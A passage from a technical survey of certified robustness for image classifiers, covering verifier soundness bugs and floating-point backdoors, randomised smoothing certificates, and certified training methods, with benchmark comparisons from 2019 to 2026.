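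Passing the benchmark does not establish soundness either. Zhou and colleagues put artificial bugs into the two verifiers and tested them on four of the networks. One bug shrank the input ball and the ranges inside the network, and it had to shrink them by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the tool, before a verifier wrongly declared any case safe. Another bug skipped subproblems in branch and bound, and it had to skip 38% to 45% of them before this happened. A verifier with ranges 20% too narrow would therefore have passed on all four networks, although Zhou and colleagues present the results as evidence that the benchmark works.

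The 2026 competition included a 60-instance version of SoundnessBench. SuperSimple's PGD found no counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, which may have helped them, but Vibecheck's result suggests that a good verifier can find failures that a standard attack misses. α,β-CROWN also received one penalty on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT received eight. A penalty can mean either a false proof or an invalid counterexample, so these figures alone don't show that either tool is still unsound. Agate, a new tool, received 955 penalties in the main track, and its developer traced poor results to a bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

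#### A perfect score on the transformers

The 2026 transformer benchmark result for ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, needs checking. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full points. On CIFAR-100, it reported only 35 proofs, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN. The transformer benchmark's designers removed the images on which a long PGD attack succeeded, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers.

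In 2023 Marabou reported 100% on the competition's transformer benchmark, and the organisers later traced this to an unsound use of an external solver. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it has that or a bug. An obvious first check would be to run ACT on SoundnessBench's two transformers, which have 20 hidden counterexamples between them.

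A more general remedy is to have the verifier write out its proof in a form that a small, separate program can check. Zhou and colleagues point out that existing tools of this kind work only with particular verifiers. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

### Rounding in the deployed network

Even a verifier without bugs may prove something about a network that differs from the one that runs, because verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. In single precision, the usual 32-bit format, $2^{24} + 1$ rounds to $2^{24}$, so $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ gives 0. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, it gives 1. The order of operations also matters. In single precision, adding 512 ones, then $2^{24}$, then $-2^{24}$ gives 512. If $2^{24}$ comes first, rounding removes each 1 and the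 result is 0.

*No Soundness in the Real World* turns these differences into backdoors. The researchers gave an MNIST classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum. Its output depends on how the computer carries out the calculation, and further neurons use it to switch the classifier's answers from right to wrong. With the same weights and test images, one of the resulting networks has 98.11% accuracy in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another shows the opposite pattern.

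Three other backdoors respond to the order of addition, which depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed at once. With one of them, the classifier's accuracy using PyTorch on a graphics processor was 0.11% for one image at a time and 98.11% for batches of ten. Another was active in only one of the eight environments tested, and the third in none.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. All ten configurations missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of the three order backdoors. All ten caught the easiest order backdoor, and four caught the middle one. *No Soundness in the Real World* attributes those four successes to luck, since none of the methods is guaranteed to cover every possible order.

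More careful arithmetic inside the verifier would not help. Many verifiers already round their lower bounds down and their upper bounds up, so that the bounds hold for the real-number network despite rounding. The trouble is that the deployed network computes a different function. (Verifiers that depend on an optimisation solver have the additional problem of errors in the solver itself. An older backdoor that exploits those fooled three of the tools, among them Tjeng and colleagues' program.)

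These demonstrations require an attacker who can alter the weights and knows something about the computer that will run the network. Without such an attacker, rounding normally changes the scores very little and should matter only when the margin is close to zero. Kaulen and colleagues did find such cases in practice, where counterexamples violated the specification on one machine but satisfied it on another. For the 2026 competition, the organisers fixed the software version used to check counterexamples. They also stopped penalising tools for counterexamples that missed a violation by at most 0.0001, but no longer let these near misses disprove another tool's proof.

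If a network comes from a trusted source, a developer can allow for ordinary rounding errors by requiring a lower bound somewhat above zero. In the toy network with a budget of 0.7, the bound of 0.1 leaves ample room for errors of a millionth. This allowance doesn't protect against a backdoor that magnifies rounding errors on purpose. The verifier has to model the deployed calculation to guard against such a backdoor. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that interval bounds hold for the deployed sum if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition. The deployed system must then use a fixed order. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural-network computations across different hardware, notes that making them exactly reproducible slows them down and takes engineering effort.

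One could also use verification tools made for ordinary software to check the code that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that such tools scale poorly to large networks. Practitioners then have to go back to models that assume unlimited numerical precision, whose proofs may not hold for the deployed code, or rely on testing alone.

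## Certifying large classifiers by adding random noise

The verifiers in the previous section follow the calculations inside a network, and they cannot always handle even a transformer with fewer than 80,000 weights. Randomised smoothing needs only the network's answers, so it works for networks of any size or design. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how much an attacker must alter the image before that answer can change. They used the result to certify classifiers for full-size ImageNet photographs, which no other kind of certified defence could handle at the time.

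### From votes to a radius

Let $f$ be the original network, or base classifier, and let $f(x)$ be the class it gives to image $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to give to a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Every pixel value gets its own Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. If the top class has a probability of at least $p$, and $p$ is above 1/2, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an $\ell_2$ distance of

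$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. A normally distributed value is less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean 90% of the time, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$. With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.9, the radius is therefore about 0.64.

This formula assumes the worst case, in which a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. If the strongest rival has a probability of at most $p_B$, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. In the example, if the strongest rival had only 5% of the votes, the radius would rise to 0.73.

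The formula can be explained by picturing the noisy copies as a cloud of points around the image. When an attacker moves the image, the whole cloud moves too, but the old and new clouds still overlap. We know only that the base classifier gives the top class to 90% of the old cloud. The top class loses the most votes if the other 10% lies entirely on the side towards which the cloud moves. The worst possible base classifier is therefore linear, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change and 0.64 from the image. After a move of 0.5, the top class still has at least 61% of the votes. After a move of 0.64, the centre of the cloud is on the boundary and the vote is tied.

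Because such a linear classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone, although a particular network may well be more robust. Cullen and colleagues mention other ways to derive a radius, such as differential privacy, but report that this worst-case argument performs best.

The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical $\ell_2$ norm of about 28, more than 40 times the radius in the example.

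### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies, and count how many get the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence bound on the class's true probability. The bound may be too high at most 0.1% of the time.
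4. If the bound is above 1/2, use it as $p$ and return the class and its radius. Otherwise abstain.

The second step needs fresh samples because the candidate may have won the first vote partly by luck, and reusing those votes would overestimate its probability.

If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower bound is 0.897, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.63. If 900 of only 1,000 copies agree, the bound falls to about 0.87 and the radius to 0.55.

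The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is only $\alpha^{1/n}$, where α is the permitted error rate. The table gives the resulting caps for α = 0.1%.

| Samples, all agreeing | Lower bound on $p$ | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9332 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

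Going from 100,000 samples to a million takes ten times the computation and raises the cap by only 14%.

### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. The original network, run once without added noise, may still misclassify a picture that differs imperceptibly from the certified one. A developer who wants the guarantee has to classify many noisy copies of every picture.

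Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and reached 65% accuracy. It abstains when the leading class isn't clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of pictures with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. The certificate limits wrong answers but doesn't prevent abstentions. An attacker can force one by moving a picture towards the edge of the certified ball, where the vote may be almost tied.

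A certificate also has a small chance of being false. An error rate of 0.1% per image allows an average of up to ten false certificates in a test set of 10,000. This is negligible compared with the other uncertainties in a certified accuracy, but it may matter to someone who needs a proof for one particular image.

The certified radius is an $\ell_2$ distance, and it must be much larger than an $\ell_\infty$ budget to cover it. A budget of 8/255 needs an $\ell_2$ radius of about 1.74 for a 32×32 colour picture and 12.2 for a 224×224 one. With 100,000 samples, a radius of 12.2 requires σ, the standard deviation of the noise, to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the full range from black to white.

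Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures tolerate more noise. Averaging 7×7 pixel blocks, for example, shrinks a 224×224 picture to 32×32 and reduces the noise sevenfold. But averaging also removes fine detail, and none of the ImageNet results below uses σ above 1. At the common ImageNet radius of 0.5, the guarantee covers $\ell_\infty$ changes of only a third of a brightness step.

### Training the base classifier

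The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the network classifies noisy images correctly. Networks trained only on clean images do this badly, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that their certified accuracy is sharply lower. To address this problem, Cohen and colleagues added noise with the same σ to the training images. Their best ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49%.

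Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, improved on this with adversarial training aimed at the smoothed classifier. Their attack uses PGD to look for a picture $x'$ within an $\ell_2$ budget that maximises

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_y(x'+\delta_i)\Big),$$

where $p_y$ is the base network's probability for the correct class and the $\delta_i$ are samples of noise. During training, $m$ is between 1 and 8. The network then learns from noisy copies of the attacked picture.

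The loss takes the logarithm after averaging the probabilities, so the attack gains little by worsening a noisy copy that the network already gets wrong. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on another. Lowering the 0.1 to 0.001 hardly affects the average, and the loss above rises only from 0.69 to 0.80. If the attack averaged the two copies' separate losses instead, the same change would raise the result from 1.20 to 3.51, and the attack would waste effort on the second copy. Cohen and colleagues had tried that version and found it ineffective.

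Adversarial training against the smoothed classifier raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5 and from 9% to 17% at 3.5. On CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at 0.5 and from 22% to 38% at 1.0. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network gave noticeably lower certified accuracy, because it does not train the network to handle noise. Training against the smoothed classifier makes the network's predictions on noisy copies of an image agree more often, so the sampling procedure certifies a larger radius.

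### Removing the noise first

Because the theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, a developer can also build one from two parts, a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. Each vote takes four steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the picture.
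2. Find the stage of the diffusion process with the same relative amount of noise, and rescale the picture to match. If the picture's weight at that stage is $\sqrt{a}$ and the noise's is $\sqrt{1-a}$, this means $\sigma^2 = (1-a)/a$.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate.

Diffusion models normally refine a picture over many steps, adding a little fresh noise each time. This makes the picture sharper, but the model may invent details that belong to another class. A single step gives a blurrier picture that is usually more faithful to the original. Carlini and colleagues found that a multi-step method without fresh noise worked better than either. At σ = 1, it raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised pictures from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times per copy.

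With single-step denoising, they certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier method. Some of this gain comes from using a stronger classifier, with 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy on ordinary images. Lei, Berner and colleagues certified 61.0% when they repeated the method with a classifier that was 81.35% accurate on ordinary images (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025).

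Two later methods address weaknesses in this approach. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) observe in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that the denoiser misestimates the noise, so the classifier receives images unlike those it was trained on. They adjust the noise with a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, denoise the result, and train the classifier on it. Lei and colleagues instead train one network to handle the noise and classify the image in a single pass.

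### Certified accuracy so far

The table compares certified accuracies in per cent, and each column heading gives the $\ell_2$ radius. The ImageNet figures in the first two rows are the ones Lei and colleagues list.

| Base classifier | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with noise (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 |
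| Adversarially trained (2019) | 56 | 43 | 37 | 27 | 73 | 58 | 48 | 38 |
| Diffusion denoiser (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 79.3 | 65.5 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Denoising and classifying in one pass (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 73.4 | 61.4 | 48.0 | 39.2 |
| Denoiser, classifier trained on its errors (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 |

Each figure uses the best σ for its radius, so a row usually combines several classifiers. In the 2022 row, the ImageNet classifier for a radius of 0.5 has 82.8% clean accuracy, but the one for a radius of 2.0 has 60.0%.

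The last row has the highest ImageNet figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet pictures, so the true value behind the 74% could easily lie between 65% and 82%. Carlini and colleagues tested 1,000, so their 71.1% is the better-supported result at that radius. However, the last row's lead at a radius of 1.5 is too large to be sampling error. On CIFAR-10, where Hedayatnia and colleagues used 500 pictures, their method leads only at the two larger radii.

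Figures for the same method can differ greatly between studies. *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 53.0% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 for a method that combines a diffusion model with a further round of local smoothing. Lei and colleagues ran the method with their own choice of classifier and got at most 28.2%.

Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, also add noise inside the network and report a certified accuracy of 55.6% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. This is well below the diffusion results, and the certificate is questionable. They calculate the radius by dividing the gap between the top two scores by four, which assumes that the network's scores change at most twice as fast as the picture. They prove this limit for a single block of the network and apply it to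 any stack of blocks. But two blocks that each double a change can together quadruple it, so this proof alone does not justify the radius. Their table also lists a certified accuracy of 0% at this radius for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25, where Cohen and colleagues measured 49%.

For CIFAR-10, the smoothing results can be compared with those of α,β-CROWN in the previous section. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 fits within an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.43, so the 65.5% certified at a radius of 0.5 also holds for that budget. This almost equals α,β-CROWN's best result of 66.04%. The smoothed classifier has 91.2% clean accuracy, compared with 83.54% for the network that α,β-CROWN verified, though the smoothed classifier benefited from pretraining on a much larger dataset. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN has the better result. It certified 35.49%, while Salman and colleagues certify at most 25% at a radius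 of 1.75.

### Choosing the noise level

Certifying a radius of 0.5 requires the correct class to win 97.7% of the votes with σ = 0.25, 84.1% with σ = 0.5 and 69.1% with σ = 1. More noise lowers the required share but makes each copy harder to recognise. The best σ therefore depends on the radius, and most researchers try 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ separately for each picture. That network's own certificate guarantees that σ stays the same throughout a ball around the picture. Without this guarantee, an attacker might alter the picture to change σ, and so change the answer. The final radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii, and their chances of error add up. The table gives the paper's certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent, with 10,000 samples.

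| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
| σ = 1 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Chosen for each picture | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

With σ = 0.5, certified accuracy drops to zero at a radius of 2.0 because 10,000 samples cap the radius at 1.6. Sun and colleagues' method, which chooses σ for each image, beats an earlier method of this kind at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. But a fixed σ of 0.5 does slightly better than their method up to 1.5, even though they fine-tuned the classifier only for their own method. Choosing σ for each image makes sense when one system must cover both small and large radii. When the required radius is known, a fixed σ chosen on images outside the test set is a better choice.

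### The cost of each certificate

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on a single graphics processor. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take over 1,500 hours.

Denoising usually adds to this computing time. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues measured nearly four minutes per ImageNet picture for the 2022 diffusion method with 10,000 samples, and 52 minutes for a variant that uses several denoising steps and repeated votes. A smaller version of their network took six seconds and certified 62.6% of pictures at a radius of 0.5. That speed makes it the most practical of these methods for certifying many pictures.

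Using fewer samples for easy pictures also reduces the average amount of computation, but as *RRISE* (2026) points out, such methods still have to run the network on noisy copies of every new picture.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept a weaker guarantee to reduce computation much further. They replace the certificate with a quick test based on one noisy copy, and use unlabelled pictures to set how strict the test must be. On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70% of pictures with 2,000 network passes each. The quick test approved 56% with 51 passes each, 50 of them to choose the label. Running the full certificate on the pictures that the quick test rejected raised the total approved to 72%, with an average of 829 passes per picture.

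The weaker guarantee holds only on average over future pictures. In this experiment, it allows the test to approve up to 5% of them despite an attack having changed the answer. That may be acceptable for a service where attackers can't choose which pictures to alter. Attackers who can choose may concentrate on the pictures for which the test fails, and the guarantee doesn't limit how often they succeed.

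Lin and colleagues avoid most of the noisy passes by approximating the network near each picture with a linear function and sampling from the resulting distribution of class probabilities. This ran up to 494 times faster than ordinary smoothing on small devices, and they report higher certified accuracy. Their confidence bound covers the error from sampling the approximation but not the difference between the approximation and the real network, so their radii are estimates, although they describe the result as a formal guarantee. These radii should not be compared directly with sampled certificates.

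## Training a classifier so that it can be certified

Randomised smoothing protects poorly against large $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A developer who wants a deterministic $\ell_\infty$ proof needs a network that a verifier can analyse. Adversarial training usually doesn't produce one, so researchers have developed training methods that aim directly for provable robustness.

### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to verify

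Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that the attack finds. The resulting network may also classify the rest of the ball correctly, but the training does not make this easy to prove. The main obstacle is unstable neurons, which loosen the linear bounds and force the verifier to split the problem. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* that a network with 1,000 ReLUs, 100 of them unstable, is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 ReLUs, all of them unstable.

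They trained MNIST networks adversarially with a budget of 0.1 and ran Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier on them.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Proved robust (%) | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only | 99.17 | 19.00 | 2,970 s |
| With a penalty on large weights ($\ell_1$) | 99.00 | 82.17 | 22 s |
| With the penalty, and small weights removed | 98.99 | 89.13 | 12 s |

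The first row covers 100 images at up to an hour per image, while the other rows cover the whole test set at up to two minutes per image. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so the first network's true robustness was probably far higher than 19%. Fewer non-zero weights made the proofs easier to find.

Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty for unstable neurons, $-\tanh(1 + ul)$, where $l$ and $u$ are the lowest and highest values that can enter a ReLU. The penalty is higher for unstable neurons because $ul$ is negative only for them. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster. On CIFAR-10, they proved 45.93% of images robust at a budget of 2/255 and 20.27% at 8/255.

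### Training on interval bounds

Certified training replaces the attack in the min-max objective with a bound. For each wrong class $j$, let $\underline{m}_j$ be the interval lower bound on the correct class's lead over $j$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{bound}} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{-\underline{m}_j}\Big).$$

This is the ordinary cross-entropy with every lead replaced by its lowest possible value, so no allowed change to the image can produce a higher loss. If the loss is below $\log 2$ (about 0.69), every $\underline{m}_j$ must be positive, and the image is certified.

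Training on this loss changes how the network computes its answer, as the earlier toy network shows. Its margin is $1.5 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. At a budget of 0.5, the interval bound is −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. Now consider a network with the margin

$$-0.5 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1 + x_2).$$

Both networks have a margin of exactly $1.5 + 2x_2$ everywhere in the ball, so an attack gives the same result on both. But the second network has an interval bound of 0.5, which is exact, and its bound loss is 0.47 instead of 0.97, so interval training favors it.

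At the start of training, the intervals are so wide that training on them alone often diverges. Developers therefore raise the budget gradually from zero and may begin with a mix of clean loss and bound loss. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) also tightens the bounds. Its method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and a linear bound for the final output, and can shift back to pure intervals as training proceeds. At a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy from 44.12% to 53.97%.

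A network trained on one kind of bound may be hard to certify with another. Zhang and colleagues trained a small MNIST network with interval bounds at a budget of 0.3. Interval bounds certified 89% of the test images, but CROWN, which usually gives much tighter bounds, certified only 35%. It therefore makes sense to try interval bounds first on such a network, especially since they need little computation.

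*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports that none of the tighter bounding methods it compared consistently beat intervals when used in training, even though one would expect tighter bounds to produce better networks. It attributes this to the shape of the loss, which, with tighter bounds, can jump as the weights change or become very sensitive to them. This makes the loss hard to minimise by following gradients. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) proposes smoothing the loss to overcome this.

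### Mixing the attack loss with the bound loss

An attack underestimates the worst-case loss and an interval bound overestimates it. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) includes a method called MTL-IBP that takes a weighted average of the two:

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}$$

Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives interval training. For the toy network, the attack loss is 0.47 and the bound loss is 0.97, so the mixed loss is 0.48 with α = 0.01 and 0.72 with α = 0.5. A low mixed loss doesn't prove that the network is robust, because it may be below the true worst-case loss. A verifier has to prove robustness after training.

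Using a similar loss on TinyImageNet, Melis and colleagues measured the effect of the weight α. As they lowered α from 0.05 towards 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then fell sharply. A small weight on the bound is enough to keep the network verifiable, and a larger one reduces accuracy. The best weight depends on the perturbation budget. For CIFAR-10, they used 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255.

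SABR, another method that combines attacks and bounds, computes intervals only over a small box around the image that the attack finds.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) compared these methods in *CTBENCH* using CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that is standard in this field. They corrected errors in earlier code and retuned every method. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results as percentages.

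| Training | Clean, 2/255 | Under attack | Certified | Clean, 8/255 | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, with PGD | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 | 78.71 | 35.93 | about 0 |
| Intervals only | 67.49 | 56.10 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.48 | 35.28 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 | 57.28 | 57.11 | 48.25 | 32.77 | 32.59 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 65.56 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 36.11 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 67.69 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 36.02 | 35.41 |

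Mixing in an attack raises both clean and certified accuracy by a wide margin at 2/255. At 8/255, it improves clean accuracy but hardly changes certified accuracy.

Careful tuning narrowed the gaps between methods. On MNIST at 0.3, Mao and colleagues' retuning reduced the best method's lead over intervals from the published 0.52 points to 0.15. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tried 300 configurations of each method to find the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. One of their CROWN-IBP networks reached 76.33% clean and 60.94% certified accuracy at 2/255, nearly nine and four points better than in the table, so much of CROWN-IBP's apparent disadvantage was due to poor tuning.

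### What each buyer gets

RobustBench lists a CROWN-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which makes it possible to compare a certified product with the best adversarially trained one.

| Network | Clean (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, five-layer network | 44.73 | 32.64 | 32.24 |
| Best adversarially trained, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68 | 73.71 | none listed |

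The first network correctly classifies 4,473 of 10,000 unaltered test pictures. Between 3,224 and 3,264 of these stay correctly classified under every allowed change. That range is only 0.4 percentage points of the test set, but the network misclassifies more than half of the pictures even when they are unaltered.

The second network classifies 9,368 ordinary pictures correctly, and 7,371 remain correct under AutoAttack, though none has a guarantee. A new attack would have to cause errors on more than 4,100 of those 7,371 pictures before this network became less robust than the first. Nothing in the record of adversarial training since 2018 suggests that this is likely, so the second network is the better choice for anyone who mainly wants correct answers. The first suits only a buyer who needs a proof and can handle the pictures that lack one in some other way.

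The comparison overstates the accuracy lost to certification, since the second network is far larger and was trained on 300 million extra images. Even without those advantages, Mao and colleagues' MTL-IBP network is now a better choice than the CROWN-IBP entry for a buyer who needs proofs. It has almost ten points more clean accuracy and three points more certified accuracy.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

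Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, tries to pass some of an adversarially trained network's accuracy to a certifiable one. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7 whose weights stay fixed. The student has the same architecture and starts from fresh weights. For each training image $x$, an attack on the student finds an altered image $x'$, and the loss is

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}(x')\big) + \alpha\,L_{\text{bound}}.$$

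The first term trains the student to give the attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one. Suppose the teacher assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog". The loss is then lowest when the student's logit for cat leads its logit for dog by $\ln(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$. With an ordinary label of 100% cat, the loss would keep falling as the lead grew. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes training smoother.

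The table compares AD-CERT with its teachers and with the CTBENCH network with the highest certified accuracy. The teachers are the five adversarially trained networks from the first section, whose certified accuracy is about zero. The CTBENCH network uses MTL-IBP, except on MNIST, where it uses TAPS. TAPS trains the first part of the network with intervals and the rest with attacks. Figures are in per cent.

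| Dataset and budget | Teacher: clean | Teacher: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: clean | AD-CERT: AutoAttack | AD-CERT: certified | CTBENCH: clean | CTBENCH: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 | 98.97 | 99.25 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 99.16 | 98.52 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 | 93.83 | 98.85 | 94.64 | 93.98 | 98.56 | 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 | 72.41 | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 78.82 | 64.41 |
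| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 | 41.99 | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 | 33.16 | 40.06 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 35.97 | 27.73 |

AD-CERT has the higher certified accuracy in every row, but on MNIST it leads by only one image at the smaller budget and three at the larger. Its leads on the other datasets are larger, at about half a point, although the two studies used different verifiers, which may account for some of the difference. AD-CERT probably has a real but small advantage on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it averaged 35.78% over three training runs, with a spread of 0.15, and MTL-IBP averaged 35.05%, with a spread of 0.90.

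MTL-IBP has outperformed AD-CERT on TinyImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues used it, without a teacher, to reach 30.67% certified and 39.75% clean accuracy. They searched for settings much more thoroughly than Melis and colleagues did, and they chose them by their results on the test images, which inflates the figures. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search using held-out training images, the results were almost always worse. They say tuning on the test set is common in the field, so differences of half a point between published methods deserve little weight.

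Another method, CC-Dist, trains the student to match the teacher's internal features instead of its probabilities. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), adding the teacher raised clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%, averaged over six runs at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

Melis and colleagues report that AD-CERT certifies up to 5.4 points more than CC-Dist. But they ran CC-Dist with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it certified only 59.80%. De Palma's own CC-Dist network certifies 64.60%, within half a point of AD-CERT, and its clean accuracy is over two points higher, so a developer could reasonably choose either.

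Certifying the whole test set still takes longer than training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT in about seven hours and certified it in three days. Kaulen and colleagues found that cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 left their CIFAR-10 comparisons unchanged, so a developer can save most of this time while choosing between networks.

### Whether adversarial training can certify more

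Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report the opposite of the results above. On CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.006, their verifier certified 67% of images for a PGD-trained network and 1% for an interval-trained one. They conclude that interval training works on simple datasets such as MNIST but fails on complex ones, perhaps because the intervals become too wide when images have more pixel values.

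The table shows their result at the largest budget, 0.008 (about 2/255), alongside two others. The last column gives certified accuracy for networks trained wholly or partly on bounds.

| Study | Network | Images | Adversarial (%) | Trained on bounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Fully connected, about 191,000 weights | 512 | 58 | 0 |
| De Palma | CNN7 | 500 | 1.2 | 64.4 |
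| Mao and colleagues | CNN7 | 10 for adversarial, 10,000 for bounds | 0 | 55.99 to 64.41 |

The near-zero result for interval training is not typical of CIFAR-10. Even the small four-layer network that Zhang and colleagues trained on intervals had a certified accuracy of 41% at 2/255. The number of pixel values cannot explain the result either, because TinyImageNet pictures have four times as many as CIFAR-10 pictures, and Mao and colleagues still certified 19.82% of them at 1/255 with interval training alone. Deshmukh and colleagues' interval-trained network did no better than their ordinary one at any CIFAR-10 budget, which suggests that the training failed.

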